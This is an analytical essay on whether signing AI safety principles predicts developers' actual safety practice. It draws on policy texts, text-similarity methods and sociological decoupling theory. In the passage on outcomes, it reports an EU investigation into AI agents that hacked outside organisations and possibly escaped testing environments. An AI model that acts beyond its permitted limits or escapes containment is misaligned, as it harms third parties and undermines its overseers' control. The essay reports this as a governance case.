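# Does agreement on written AI principles predict agreement in safety practice?

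## What would it mean for AI principles and safety practice to converge?

Since the late 2010s, governments, international bodies and AI companies have published many statements of AI principles, most of which name safety, transparency, accountability, fairness and human oversight. Those who sign the same statements may still differ in their safety practice. In May 2024, for example, the French company Mistral AI and 15 other companies joined the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a set of promises about how to handle severe risks from advanced models. Mistral also signed the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). But it came last when seven outside experts graded nine leading AI companies in July 2026 for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular review of safety practices by the non-profit Future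 of Life Institute.

Convergence means that countries or companies become more similar over time, but the term is of little use unless we specify what is becoming similar. Two companies can sign the same promise and test their models quite differently, and two countries can pass nearly the same law while only one ever issues fines. So it helps to measure five layers separately: the wording of principles, binding law, enforcement, developers' practices, and real-world outcomes.

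### The main documents

A handful of texts dominate the subject. Some are voluntary commitments, which are public promises a company makes, usually to a government, with no legal penalty of their own. Others are agreements between states, and a few are laws.

- The OECD AI Principles date from 2019 and were the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, revised them in 2024, and the OECD's *Evolving with innovation* counts 47 jurisdictions that endorse them.
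- The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is a wider, non-binding text that the member states of the UN's education, science and culture agency adopted in 2021.
- The G7 Hiroshima code of conduct is a voluntary code for organisations that develop advanced AI. The G7 governments issued it in October 2023, and since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting framework in which companies describe how they apply it.
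- The 2023 White House commitments are promises that leading US developers made to the Biden administration. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies stated that they meant to keep them until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.
- The 2024 Seoul commitments, which Mistral signed, centre on a promise to publish a safety framework: a company's own policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models.
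- The EU AI Act is a binding regulation from 2024. Its code of practice is a voluntary companion from July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots.
- SB 53, or the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), is a state law under which the largest developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it.

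### One principle through five layers

Hardly anyone objects to the idea that a developer should test a model before releasing it, so it is a good example to trace from principle to practice.

A tally of principles would count the OECD principles, the White House commitments and the Seoul commitments as agreeing on safety, though they differ in what they commit their signatories to do. The OECD lists "robustness, security and safety" among its five principles, but in terms too general to imply any particular test. The companies that made the White House commitments promised internal and external red-teaming, in which people attack a model on purpose to find its failures, but only for models more powerful than any on the market at the time, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. The Seoul signatories undertook to assess risks throughout a model's life, "including before deploying" it, and to hold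 a model back altogether if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set.

The word "safety" may also mean different things in different places. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured which terms were most closely associated with "safety" in EU, US and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025. The closest term was "health" in the EU texts, "robustness" in the American ones and "stability" in the Chinese ones, though the Chinese term *anquan* means both safety and security. They conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary to regulate different things. Word associations are not quite enough to support that conclusion, but they do give a reason to doubt that officials in Brussels and Beijing would want the same things from a "safety test".

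Binding law has to spell out the duty. Under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods and must conduct and document adversarial testing. The pre-release timing comes from the preamble, not from that clause. In *Recital 114*, EU lawmakers wrote that evaluation should happen in particular before a model first goes on the market. Recitals guide how courts read a law but create no duties by themselves.

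California's SB 53, by contrast, leaves the choice of tests largely to the company, which describes its methods in its own framework. The law's main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. By the day such a company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, along with the results and the extent to which outsiders took part. A developer that skipped testing could therefore break EU law by not running the test, and California law by not following its framework or not publishing the report.

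Someone also has to check that developers comply. The duties in Article 55, which include testing, applied from 2 August 2025, but the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) lists the office's powers to access models for evaluation, order developers to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Its capacity to use these powers is less certain. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 staff.

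The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Such requests yield a company's account of its testing, which may not match the testing it did. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories argued that the most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the means to verify those declarations. In California, the Attorney General enforces the law and can seek civil penalties, according to the digest to the State of California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Regulators could therefore treat the same sentence about testing very differently, depending on who reads the reports,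 how many readers there are, and what they may demand.

Developers' safety documents are easy to confuse with their practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists features that company frameworks share, including when tests are run (before deployment, during training and after deployment) and conditions for halting a release. These are still written policies. Practice is what happens in the weeks before a launch, including who runs the tests, how long they get, and whether a bad result can delay the release. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI, another Seoul signatory, had no procedure linking a breach of its risk thresholds to its decisions about deployment. Without such a procedure, a company can test every model and still release them all, whatever the results.

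The last layer is outcomes, which are the reason for having the principle. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and it was unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. By late November, Uuk reported, the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. A promise to test before release doesn't protect against damage a model does during testing, even if the company keeps the promise. Outcomes are also the hardest layer to compare between companies, because they depend on luck and on how many people use a model and for what.

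### Names for the gaps

Researchers who study organisations and law have terms for what can go wrong between layers. In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation formally adopts a rule but does not carry it out. Mistral may be an example. As a Seoul signatory, it promised to publish a safety framework by early 2025, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still advising it to publish a full one. In means-ends decoupling, an organisation carries out the rule but the rule does not achieve its purpose, as when an agent escapes during a safety test that was supposed to contain it.

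Symbolic compliance means adopting the visible signs of a rule, such as a policy, a job title or a report, without changing the decisions that the rule is meant to govern. Substantive compliance means following the rule in a way that changes those decisions. Outsiders may be unable to tell the two apart. Suppose a company tests a model, finds nothing wrong and launches on the planned date. The test may have been sincere, or it may have been a formality that could never have stopped the launch. The published report might read the same either way, so cases in which a test goes badly are more revealing.

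A legal transplant is a rule or institution that lawmakers copy from another legal system. Copied law tends to work less well where nobody adapted it to local conditions and its users did not already know it, which scholars call the transplant effect. For instance, a country could copy the EU's Article 55 word for word but have no office able to evaluate a model. A developer there would have much less to fear from ignoring the rule than a developer in the EU.

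### Two ways to converge

Economists have used two measures to study whether poor countries catch up with rich ones, and both apply well here. Suppose an auditor scores four developers from 0 to 100 on how thoroughly they test before release, and scores them again three years later.

| Developer | First score | Second score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | +20 |
| B | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 0 |
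| D | 80 | 70 | −10 |

Sigma-convergence means that the spread falls over time. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, written with the Greek letter sigma. Here the standard deviation across the four companies halves, from 22.4 points to 11.2.

Beta-convergence means that those who start behind improve more than those who start ahead. To check for it, one fits the line change = a + b × first score to the results. A negative b, the "beta", means there is beta-convergence. In the table, the line fits exactly with a = 30 and b = −0.5, so every ten extra points on the first score go with five points less improvement.

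Beta-convergence and a falling spread happen together here, but they need not. Suppose one developer scores 20 and another scores 50. Three years later, the weaker one has overhauled its testing and scores 90, while the other scores 60. The laggard gained 70 points and the leader gained 10, which is beta-convergence, yet the gap between them is still 30 points. The spread can fall only if laggards improve relative to leaders, but laggards can also overtake the leaders and leave the spread as wide as it was.

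The right measure of convergence depends on who is using it. A customer who wants to treat all signatories of a code as interchangeable needs the differences between their safety practices to be small. A government that hopes a code will improve safety at the weakest companies should look at those companies' practices.

Neither measure shows whether developers are improving or getting worse, though. Developer D got worse in the table, and its decline counted towards convergence on both measures. If D, the best company, had fallen from 80 to 60 while A, B and C stayed the same, the spread would still have narrowed. This is a realistic worry, since the Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that several of the leading developers had weakened earlier pledges to pause.

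Measurement error can also make companies appear to converge. A company that the auditor scored too low the first time will tend to score higher the second time even if it has changed nothing, so error alone produces a negative beta. Any test of convergence needs at least two measurements. A single ranking, like the one in which Mistral came last, shows how far apart companies are at one moment but not whether they are getting closer.

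### Prediction and cause

Agreement on principles predicts safety practice if knowing who signed helps someone guess companies' practices more accurately. The claim that agreement causes safety practice is stronger, because it means that a company that signed would have behaved differently if it hadn't. Politicians tend to make the stronger claim. In the UK government's announcement of the Seoul commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the prime minister Rishi Sunak said that the commitments would ensure transparency and accountability from the leading companies.

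A hypothetical example shows the difference between predicting safety practice and causing it. Suppose ten of twenty developers sign a commitment to test before release, and eight of the signers and three of the non-signers test. Without knowing who signed, we would estimate a 55 percent chance (11 in 20) that a given developer tests. Knowing whether it signed improves the estimate, to 80 percent for a signer and 30 percent for a non-signer. But if all eight signers that test were already testing the year before they signed, and would have continued anyway, then signing caused none of the testing, even though it predicts testing just as well. The difference between the groups is a selection effect, because it existed before anyone signed.

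At least one signatory of the Seoul commitments already had the kind of document it was promising to produce. In the same announcement, OpenAI's Anna Makanju compared the commitments to the company's Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had adopted the previous year.

Signing a set of principles can be a useful predictor of safety practice even if it doesn't cause it. An enforcement unit with 36 people cannot examine every developer at once, so if non-signers do test less, it makes sense to examine them first. A hospital choosing between two suppliers of AI software can also use signing as a guide if signers are more careful, whatever the reason. But anyone who wants to change behaviour needs to know whether signing causes the difference. In the invented example, a government that persuaded the ten holdouts to sign might not increase testing.

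Signing also becomes a weaker predictor of safety practice as companies gain other reasons to sign. The European Commission, for example, offers signatories of its code a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. These are sensible incentives, but they have nothing to do with how carefully a company tests. Signatures also can't distinguish between companies that have all signed. Anthropic and Mistral had both signed the Seoul commitments and the EU code, yet Anthropic came first in the July 2026 index and Mistral came last, though two companies are too few to refute a general tendency.

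## How closely do the written principles agree?

Statements of AI principles largely agree on which topics matter, but agree much less on what anyone should do about them. Researchers also find more or less agreement depending on how they measure it.

### Counting principles

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of AI guidelines from governments, companies, universities and other bodies, and sorted their contents under eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. The researchers concluded that a global convergence was emerging, because each of these five principles appeared in more than half of the documents.

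Appearing in more than half of the 84 documents is a weak test of agreement. If we pick two of them at random, there is only a 31 percent chance that both mention privacy, and even for transparency the chance is 75 percent. The review also pooled guidelines from several years without comparing earlier ones with later ones, so it doesn't show whether they became more similar over time.

The totals also depend on how broad each heading is. Jobin and her colleagues put "safety" under non-maleficence, along with security, precaution and bodily integrity. Their heading for justice and fairness included non-discrimination, diversity, accessibility and the right to challenge a decision. So a company that promised to make its AI widely available would count as agreeing with a regulator that wanted people to be able to appeal an AI's decisions.

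A year later, Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, grouped 47 principles from 36 documents into eight themes. Most of their percentages are much higher than the earlier study's.

| Principle | Jobin and colleagues (84 documents) | Fjeld and colleagues (36 documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 94% |
| Fairness | 81% | 100% |
| Accountability | 71% | 97% |
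| Safety | 71%, within "non-maleficence" | 81% |
| Privacy | 56% | 97% |
| Human control | no heading | 69% |

The two teams chose different documents and used different headings, so the table doesn't show that agreement surged within a year. For example, the earlier count has no separate row for human oversight, which is now standard in lists of AI principles.

The largest of these reviews, *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), identified 17 principles in 200 documents from 37 countries. Of these documents, 78 percent called for reliability or safety. Transparency was not among the ten most cited principles in 2014 but was the most cited by 2018. Governments most often named transparency, companies reliability, and campaign groups fairness. About 98 percent of the documents proposed guidelines with no legal force, and only 2 percent offered practical tools for applying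 them.

All three teams warned that documents can use the same term to mean different things. In the documents that Jobin and colleagues read, transparency could mean disclosing source code, how a company uses data, a system's limitations, or who had invested in it. Data protection authorities and non-profits tended to propose audits to achieve it, while companies tended to propose technical solutions. Different guidelines held developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry responsible for AI, and they differed on whether an AI system could be accountable. Harm usually meant discrimination, loss of privacy or physical injury, but a few documents included loss of skills or trust. The documents also differed on why a principle mattered, whom it applied to and how to implement it.

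Some of these differences would lead to opposite policies. Corrêa and colleagues repeat an example from the 2020 review, about two documents that both endorse privacy and so both add to its count. A Chinese white paper from 2018 allowed for AI that gathers more information about people than they have consented to give. An Indian discussion paper called for the public to learn enough about data collection to give meaningful consent.

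### What national strategies have in common

Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, looked for national AI strategies from 205 states and analysed the 74 they could obtain in English. They listed goals, approaches and principles from the texts and recorded which ones each strategy contained.

Of the 74 strategies, 71 include support for AI research, 68 include ethical use of AI, 61 include building national capacity, and 59 include becoming a leader in AI. Only 23 include human rights among their goals, and 15 include national security. Human dignity appears in fewer than 35, as does diversity and inclusion. Fewer than 30 encourage public consultation, and fewer than 30 focus on the legislation and regulation that might enforce ethical use.

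Strategies agree on an item when most of them leave it out, just as they do when most include it, so Faveri and Bhasin are not quite right to treat common items as signs of convergence and rare ones as signs of divergence. One of their examples of convergence is becoming an AI leader, which 59 strategies include. National security is an example of divergence, but 59 strategies leave it out, so the countries are equally alike on both items, and the standard deviation is 0.40 for each. For a yes-or-no item, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of strategies that include the item. It peaks at 0.50, when half of the strategies include the item. Human rights, at 0.46, is close to that peak, so governments do differ on whether to make it a goal.

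An item missing from a strategy may still be government policy. The two researchers point out that many countries deal with national security in separate documents. They also report that convergence sped up after 2020, but this is hard to establish from their data because they plotted raw totals for each year, and the number of strategies published in a year ranged from 3 to 18. They acknowledge that raw totals can mislead, and that percentages would hardly help with so few strategies in some years.

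### The same words from international bodies

We might expect more agreement among international organisations, which share members and borrow from each other. The G20, for instance, based its AI principles on the OECD's, so counting both as independent endorsements of transparency would overstate the consensus.

*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 documents from such bodies, eight of them from the EU. A legal researcher on the team coded six of the 13 by hand and found 75 concepts, 18 of which appeared in all six. The team also used software to group sentences from all 13 documents by topic, and people then labelled the groups. This produced 100 topics in the EU documents and 58 in the others, with 26 in common. The shared topics are about a fifth of the 132 distinct topics, though that figure depends on how finely the team divided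 and labelled them.

Researchers have concluded that international bodies use terms such as "trustworthy" and "human-centric" AI to express different values. This is a plausible interpretation of the documents, but they did not measure it. They have firmer evidence that the EU's own vocabulary changed. Accountability was a core principle for the expert group that advised the European Commission in the late 2010s, but it is less prominent in the AI Act and the guidance that followed, where the EU writes more about compliance and enforcement.

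The EU gave itself the power to fine AI companies in the same years that a simple count of principles would show it retreating from accountability. Golpayegani and her colleagues think the AI Act still leaves gaps in holding data providers and model developers to account. Whether the EU has retreated depends on what the law requires, and how often the word "accountability" appears is a poor guide to that.

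### The words around "safety"

Guo and Zhang tried to infer what "safety" means in EU, American and Chinese texts from the words around it. They concluded that the three governments regulate such different things under that name that technical adjustments cannot reconcile their rules. If they are right, agreement on the principle of safety is almost useless for predicting practice.

The study began with laws, executive orders and strategy documents, including the EU AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Software split the texts into words, treating fixed expressions such as "high risk" as single words. It then moved a 15-word window, roughly the length of a clause in a policy document, along each text and recorded which words appeared in it together.

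Frequent words will often share a window by chance. To correct for this, Guo and Zhang used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often two words appear together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain word x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both words. Suppose a text has 1,024 windows, with "safety" in 128 of them and "health" in 64. If the words were unrelated, we would expect to find both in about 8 windows. If we find both in 32, they appear together four times as often as expected by chance. Log₂(4) is 2 and −log₂(32/1,024) is 5, so the NPMI is 2/5, or 0.4. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means the words only appear together.

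Guo and Zhang also linked associated words into a network for each government and measured which words were most central. A word's degree centrality is the share of other words in the network that it is linked to. Eigenvector centrality also takes account of how well connected those other words are. By eigenvector centrality, the EU network centres on procedures such as "conformity assessment", the American one on sectors such as education, employment and finance, and the Chinese one on generated content and its labelling. Guo and Zhang call the Chinese word *anquan* (safety or security) a "super-node", but its degree centrality is 0.286, the same as that of "safety" in the other two networks. It ranks first in the Chinese network only because the other Chinese words have fewer links.

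The findings about "safety" itself rest on very different amounts of text.

| Texts | Mentions of "safety" | Closest word | NPMI | Windows with that word | Windows with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 154 | health | 0.52 | 975 | 715 |
| US | 26 | robustness | 0.38 | 15 | 14 |
| China | 196 (*anquan*) | stability | 0.24 | 135 | 128 |

The moving window covers each word 15 times, so a word that appears in only 15 windows must occur just once. "Robustness" occurs once in all of the American texts, where it happens to be right next to "safety". The next-ranked word, "reliability", also occurs once. This is very weak evidence for the claim that Americans think of safety as an engineering property.

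The EU texts pair "robustness" with "safety" more often than the American ones do: "robustness" is in 9 percent of the EU windows that contain "safety", compared with 5 percent of the American ones. It scores lower in the EU texts because they also use it in many other places, and NPMI gives higher scores to rare words that appear near "safety". The Chinese result has a milder version of the same problem. "Stability" nearly always appears near *anquan*, but only 6 percent of the windows with *anquan* contain "stability". The link between safety and health in the EU texts is much more solid, since 44 percent of the windows with "safety" also contain "health".

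The choice of documents may explain some of the other contrasts. Any product safety law will mention conformity assessments, and a diplomatic statement probably won't, whichever government writes it. Researchers would have to compare laws with laws, or check how much two documents from the same government differ, to separate national differences from differences between kinds of document.

The American texts are also out of date. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) describes a July 2025 order that federal agencies should buy only language models that comply with two "Unbiased AI Principles", and the detailed guidance that followed in December. Guo and Zhang trace each government's vocabulary to long-standing institutions, such as a market-liberal approach in the US. If a new president can change the vocabulary within months, some of what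 they measured was probably the outlook of one administration.

Still, a word's position in a legal text can reveal something about governance. Calling a system "high-risk" under the AI Act triggers a set of legal duties, so it makes sense that the term is central in the EU network. The words near *anquan* include "evaluation", "grading" and "filing", all of which Chinese officials require of companies. But in both cases the evidence comes from knowing the words' legal effects, and the network adds little to a careful reading.

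It is harder to infer from these different associations that the governments are talking about different things. An EU official worried about health and a Chinese official worried about stability could be examining the same chatbot, and might ask its developer for some of the same tests. Guo and Zhang accept that policy texts may differ from enforcement. Their study supports the more modest conclusion that governments attach different concerns to the word "safety", and the evidence is strongest for the EU.

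### Similar sentences, different duties

Other researchers compare whole passages instead of single words, most simply by looking for identical phrases. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) counts the phrases of five, eight and ten words that American states share in their guidance for schools, and shows an example of copying among West Virginia's guidance, Utah's guidance and a TeachAI template. Long identical phrases are good evidence of copying, because two authors seldom write the same ten words in a row by accident. But they don't show who copied whom, and the method misses anything an author has reworded.

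Researchers use embeddings to catch paraphrases. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures how similar the sentences are. Identical sentences score 1 and unrelated ones score near 0. The schools study treats a score of 0.80 as a close paraphrase and 0.98 as verbatim.

Neither method was designed to compare obligations. Consider two invented clauses:

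- Before release, the developer must assess each model for severe risks and must not release any model that exceeds the risk threshold set by the regulator.
- Before release, the developer must assess each model for severe risks and must report any model that exceeds the risk threshold set by the developer.

The second clause has 25 words, and 23 of them appear in the same order in the first. Of its 21 five-word phrases, 15 are also in the first. If we represent each clause by how often it uses each word, the cosine between them is 0.93. Yet the first clause keeps a dangerous model off the market, while the second lets the developer decide what counts as dangerous and release the model anyway, as long as it files a report. A rule that "companies may launch only those systems whose dangers stay below an official limit" has almost the same effect as the first clause but shares no words with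 it.

Embeddings should identify that last rule as a paraphrase, but they are worse at detecting small changes that reverse a meaning. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes this to the way researchers define similarity, which mainly reflects topic and leaves out negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence saying that extra funding may be available for a grant programme. The sentence and a copy with "not" added had a similarity of 0.98, higher than the 0.96 between two versions that both offered the funding. Laws contain many long sentences in which one "not", "may" or "unless" determines what a company has to do.

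Scores for AI policies also tend to be close together, because the policies are all about AI. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) compared policy documents with categories of regulation, and most scores fell between 40 and 65 out of 100. One policy on building secure AI scored 64 for cybersecurity, 56 for testing and 55 for human oversight. The researchers see this as a sign that AI policies cover several subjects at once, but it could equally mean that the measure doesn't distinguish well between them.

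The result can also depend on how researchers combine sentence scores into a document score. *Semantic Alignment Between Normative Theories of Ethics and the European Union* (2026) compares the AI Act with several ethical theories, using eight language models and three ways of combining scores. Duty-based ethics came closest to the Act every time. But two of the three methods also give higher scores to internally consistent documents, so a repetitive text can score higher without being any closer to the Act in meaning.

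Agreement in wording mostly reflects which subjects the writers felt they had to mention, and sometimes which existing texts they drew on. This is still useful to know, since a government that never mentions testing is unlikely to require it. But to find out whether two documents agree about conduct, someone has to read each clause and record who must act, what they must do, who sets the standard and what happens if they fail. Documents agree less on these questions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds convergence in the form that governance takes but not in the obligations it imposes.

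## Why do organisations adopt rules they do not follow?

Two companies may sign the same obligation, but only one may carry it out. Sociologists have studied such gaps between rules and practice since the 1970s, mostly in schools, hospitals and large companies. Their main explanation is that organisations benefit from adopting a rule whether or not anyone follows it.

### Rules as a source of legitimacy

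Most theorists once assumed that organisations had formal rules to help coordinate complicated work. But researchers kept finding workplaces where staff often broke the rules and managers didn't carry out their own decisions. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) tried to explain why organisations kept adding rules and departments anyway.

Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt such rules to gain legitimacy, meaning that outsiders accept them as proper and competent. Laws, professions and public opinion shape people's idea of what a proper organisation contains, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. Meyer and Rowan called these ideas "myths" because people take it for granted that such things work. An organisation without the expected parts looks careless even if it does its job well, while one that has them finds it easier to attract money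 and support and to defend itself against charges of negligence.

The rules and structures that outsiders expect an organisation to have often get in the way of its work, because general rules suit particular cases badly and different outsiders demand incompatible things. An organisation that refused these demands would lose support. Admitting that its rules don't suit its work would damage its standing, and promising reform would concede that its current structure is inadequate. Meyer and Rowan argue that a more stable solution is decoupling, where the organisation keeps the formal structure on display and lets staff work as circumstances require.

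This arrangement works best when nobody examines the work closely, so Meyer and Rowan expect decoupled organisations to set vague goals, leave decisions to professionals and avoid collecting data on results. In their example, hospitals aim to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information about cure rates. Outsiders often cooperate, as when accrediting agencies and government departments accept credentials instead of inspecting the work.

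An organisation can adopt rules it does not follow without being dishonest. Meyer and Rowan thought that staff in such organisations usually act in good faith and work hard to make things turn out well. They took no position on whether these organisations serve society worse than others.

They also observed that organisations in the same industry tend to have similar formal structures but may differ a great deal in practice. If so, we should expect AI companies to publish similar principles whether or not they test their models in similar ways, because they all want approval from the same governments, customers and journalists. Similar principles would then be equally poor evidence of shared practice and of companies ignoring their principles.

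Decoupling should be less common where outsiders can judge the product. Meyer and Rowan contrast carmakers with schools because customers and governments can inspect each car, but it is harder to discredit a high school graduate. AI developers resemble both. A customer soon notices whether a model writes working code, but can't see whether the developer tested it properly for severe risks, or whether a bad result would have delayed the launch. A developer might therefore manage its safety procedures more loosely than its models' capabilities.

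Meyer and Rowan's article is theoretical. They illustrated their claims with examples and suggested studies that could test them, but did not measure how often organisations decouple.

### Why organisations come to look alike

In an essay that first appeared in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, tried to account for what they called "such startling homogeneity of organizational forms and practices". They described three pressures that make organisations more similar:

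- Coercive pressure comes from political influence and the need for legitimacy, as when a government requires every large developer to publish a safety framework.
- Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. A developer that doesn't know how to manage severe risks might copy the framework of a rival that seems to know.
- Normative pressure comes from professions. Safety researchers who trained together and move between companies are likely to bring the same ideas about how to test a model.

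These pressures could lead companies to adopt the same document but different practices. A company that copies a rival can copy only what it can see, usually the published text. Researchers who change employers bring their working habits as well as their vocabulary. The effect of coercion probably depends on what officials check, since a company can satisfy a demand for a document by writing one. We may therefore learn more about a company's practice from its reasons for adopting a principle than from the adoption itself.

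DiMaggio and Powell give reasons why organisations might become alike even if nobody has shown that the shared approach works. They wanted to explain similar practices as well as similar structures, so their theory does not imply that organisations are alike only on paper.

### Buybacks that companies announced but did not carry out

The best-known statistical study of decoupling is about share buybacks. When a company buys back its own shares, it hands spare cash to shareholders, which leaves managers less to spend on their own projects. In the late 1980s, large American companies were under pressure to show that they were keeping managers in check, and adopting a buyback programme was one way to do so. But announcing a programme doesn't usually oblige a company to buy any shares.

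*Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, by Westphal and Zajac, examined which companies carried out the share buyback programmes they had announced. The sample consisted of 412 industrial and service companies between 1985 and 1991, according to Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022) in *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*. Some companies bought back shares as announced, while others left their programmes largely symbolic. This decoupling was more likely both where top executives had power over the board and where they had learned, from their own experience or from contacts elsewhere, that a company could announce a programme without carrying it out.

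This is better evidence than anecdotes because the companies had adopted the same kind of policy and the researchers could compare it with what the companies spent. The study is still observational, so powerful executives may not have caused the gap. A company can also have a good reason to abandon a buyback, such as a rise in its share price or a sudden need for cash, but it is not clear why such reasons would be more common at companies with weak boards.

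Jabbouri and colleagues also describe a study of 112 German companies in the 1990s, in which the gap between policy and practice was smaller where powerful people were committed to the policy. Both studies suggest it matters who holds power inside an organisation. For an AI developer, the equivalent question is whether anyone who cares about the safety framework can delay a launch.

The buyback study would be much harder to repeat for AI safety. Companies report share purchases in their accounts, but a developer that cuts a test from three weeks to three days does not have to tell anyone.

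### Following a rule without achieving its purpose

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) argues that growing demands for accountability were pushing organisations to carry out their policies. An organisation that adopts a rule and ignores it may now look dishonest instead of legitimate. Bromley and Powell thought researchers were concentrating on ignored rules when means-ends decoupling, in which people follow a rule but it doesn't achieve its purpose, was more common and more consequential.

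Jabbouri and colleagues give several examples. The UK police service introduced part-time working, but the number of part-time posts barely rose. A study of 708 American companies from 1971 to 2002 found that some spent heavily on workforce programmes that had little or no effect.

The two kinds of decoupling tend to occur in different conditions, and they need different remedies.

| | Policy-practice decoupling | Means-ends decoupling |
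|---|---|---|
| When it is likely | Few people monitor the rule or punish breaches | People monitor the activity, but its results are hard to measure |
| An AI example | A developer promises to test before release but skips the tests | A developer runs every promised test, but the tests miss the failures that later cause harm |
| What an inspector would find | Missing or unfinished tests | Complete records |
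| What might help | Inspections and penalties | Research into which tests predict harm |

Bromley and Powell also expected means-ends decoupling where staff champion a cause from outside the organisation, and where the organisation answers to people with conflicting demands. Both conditions apply to AI developers, whose investors want rapid launches while governments want caution.

If Bromley and Powell are right, stricter enforcement can close the gap between rules and practice but open another between practice and safety. An inspector who counts completed tests encourages developers to run tests that are easy to count. Bromley and Powell warn that organisations monitoring activities of unclear value develop more complicated internal structures, constantly reform themselves, and often divert resources from their main goals. A developer could build a large compliance department without making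 its models any safer.

Jabbouri and colleagues believe that means-ends decoupling has become the more common kind, but this is hard to confirm. Their evidence comes from 60 articles, chosen from the 219 results of a search for articles about decoupling. Researchers write about decoupling where they find it, so these articles can show how it happens but not how often. The pressures that Bromley and Powell described also may not have reached AI, where the EU's evaluation unit is still small.

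### When courts accept the symbols

The sociologist Lauren Edelman described another way for a rule to lose its force, which she called legal endogeneity. In *Working Law* (2016), she argued that judges can come to treat an organisation's symbols of compliance as compliance itself. The organisations that the law regulates then help determine what it requires.

Edelman's main example is American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but gave employers little guidance on how to comply. Employers responded by writing anti-discrimination policies, opening equal-opportunity offices and setting up grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers promoted these measures as the way to satisfy the law. Once the measures were common, judges began to treat them as evidence that an employer was fair, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman and her colleagues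 studied federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that this deference grew over time.

In two sexual harassment cases in 1998, the Supreme Court gave such procedures a formal role in employers' legal defence. In some circumstances, an employer can now defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures available. An anti-harassment policy helps to show reasonable care. A good complaints procedure does protect people, but this defence gives employers a reason to have a procedure even if employees are afraid to use it.

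In ordinary decoupling, a determined inspector can expose the gap between a policy and what people do. In Edelman's account, though, the inspector may not see a gap, because the inspector's standard for compliance came from the industry.

Something similar could happen under AI law. Regulators may look to the leading developers to decide what counts as "state-of-the-art" evaluation under the EU AI Act. If those developers all adopted the same weak test, it could become the standard. California's SB 53 goes further by making each company's own framework a benchmark for its conduct. But these laws are too new for anyone to repeat Edelman's study on them.

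Privacy law has had longer to develop, and scholars disagree about what it has achieved. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) summarises both views. Bamberger and Mulligan credit privacy officers with establishing new norms inside companies through internal audits and specialist engineering teams. Waldman argues that companies keep these staff away from product decisions, and that extensive paperwork satisfies the rules but does little for consumers.

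### When talk changes practice

Some scholars think people are too quick to condemn a gap between words and deeds. In *CSR as aspirational talk* (2013), a paper on corporate social responsibility, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen argued that companies can improve by promising more than they currently do. A public promise gives employees, customers and campaigners something to quote when the company falls short, and it can change what managers expect of themselves. If critics treated every unfulfilled aim as hypocrisy, companies might promise only what they were already doing.

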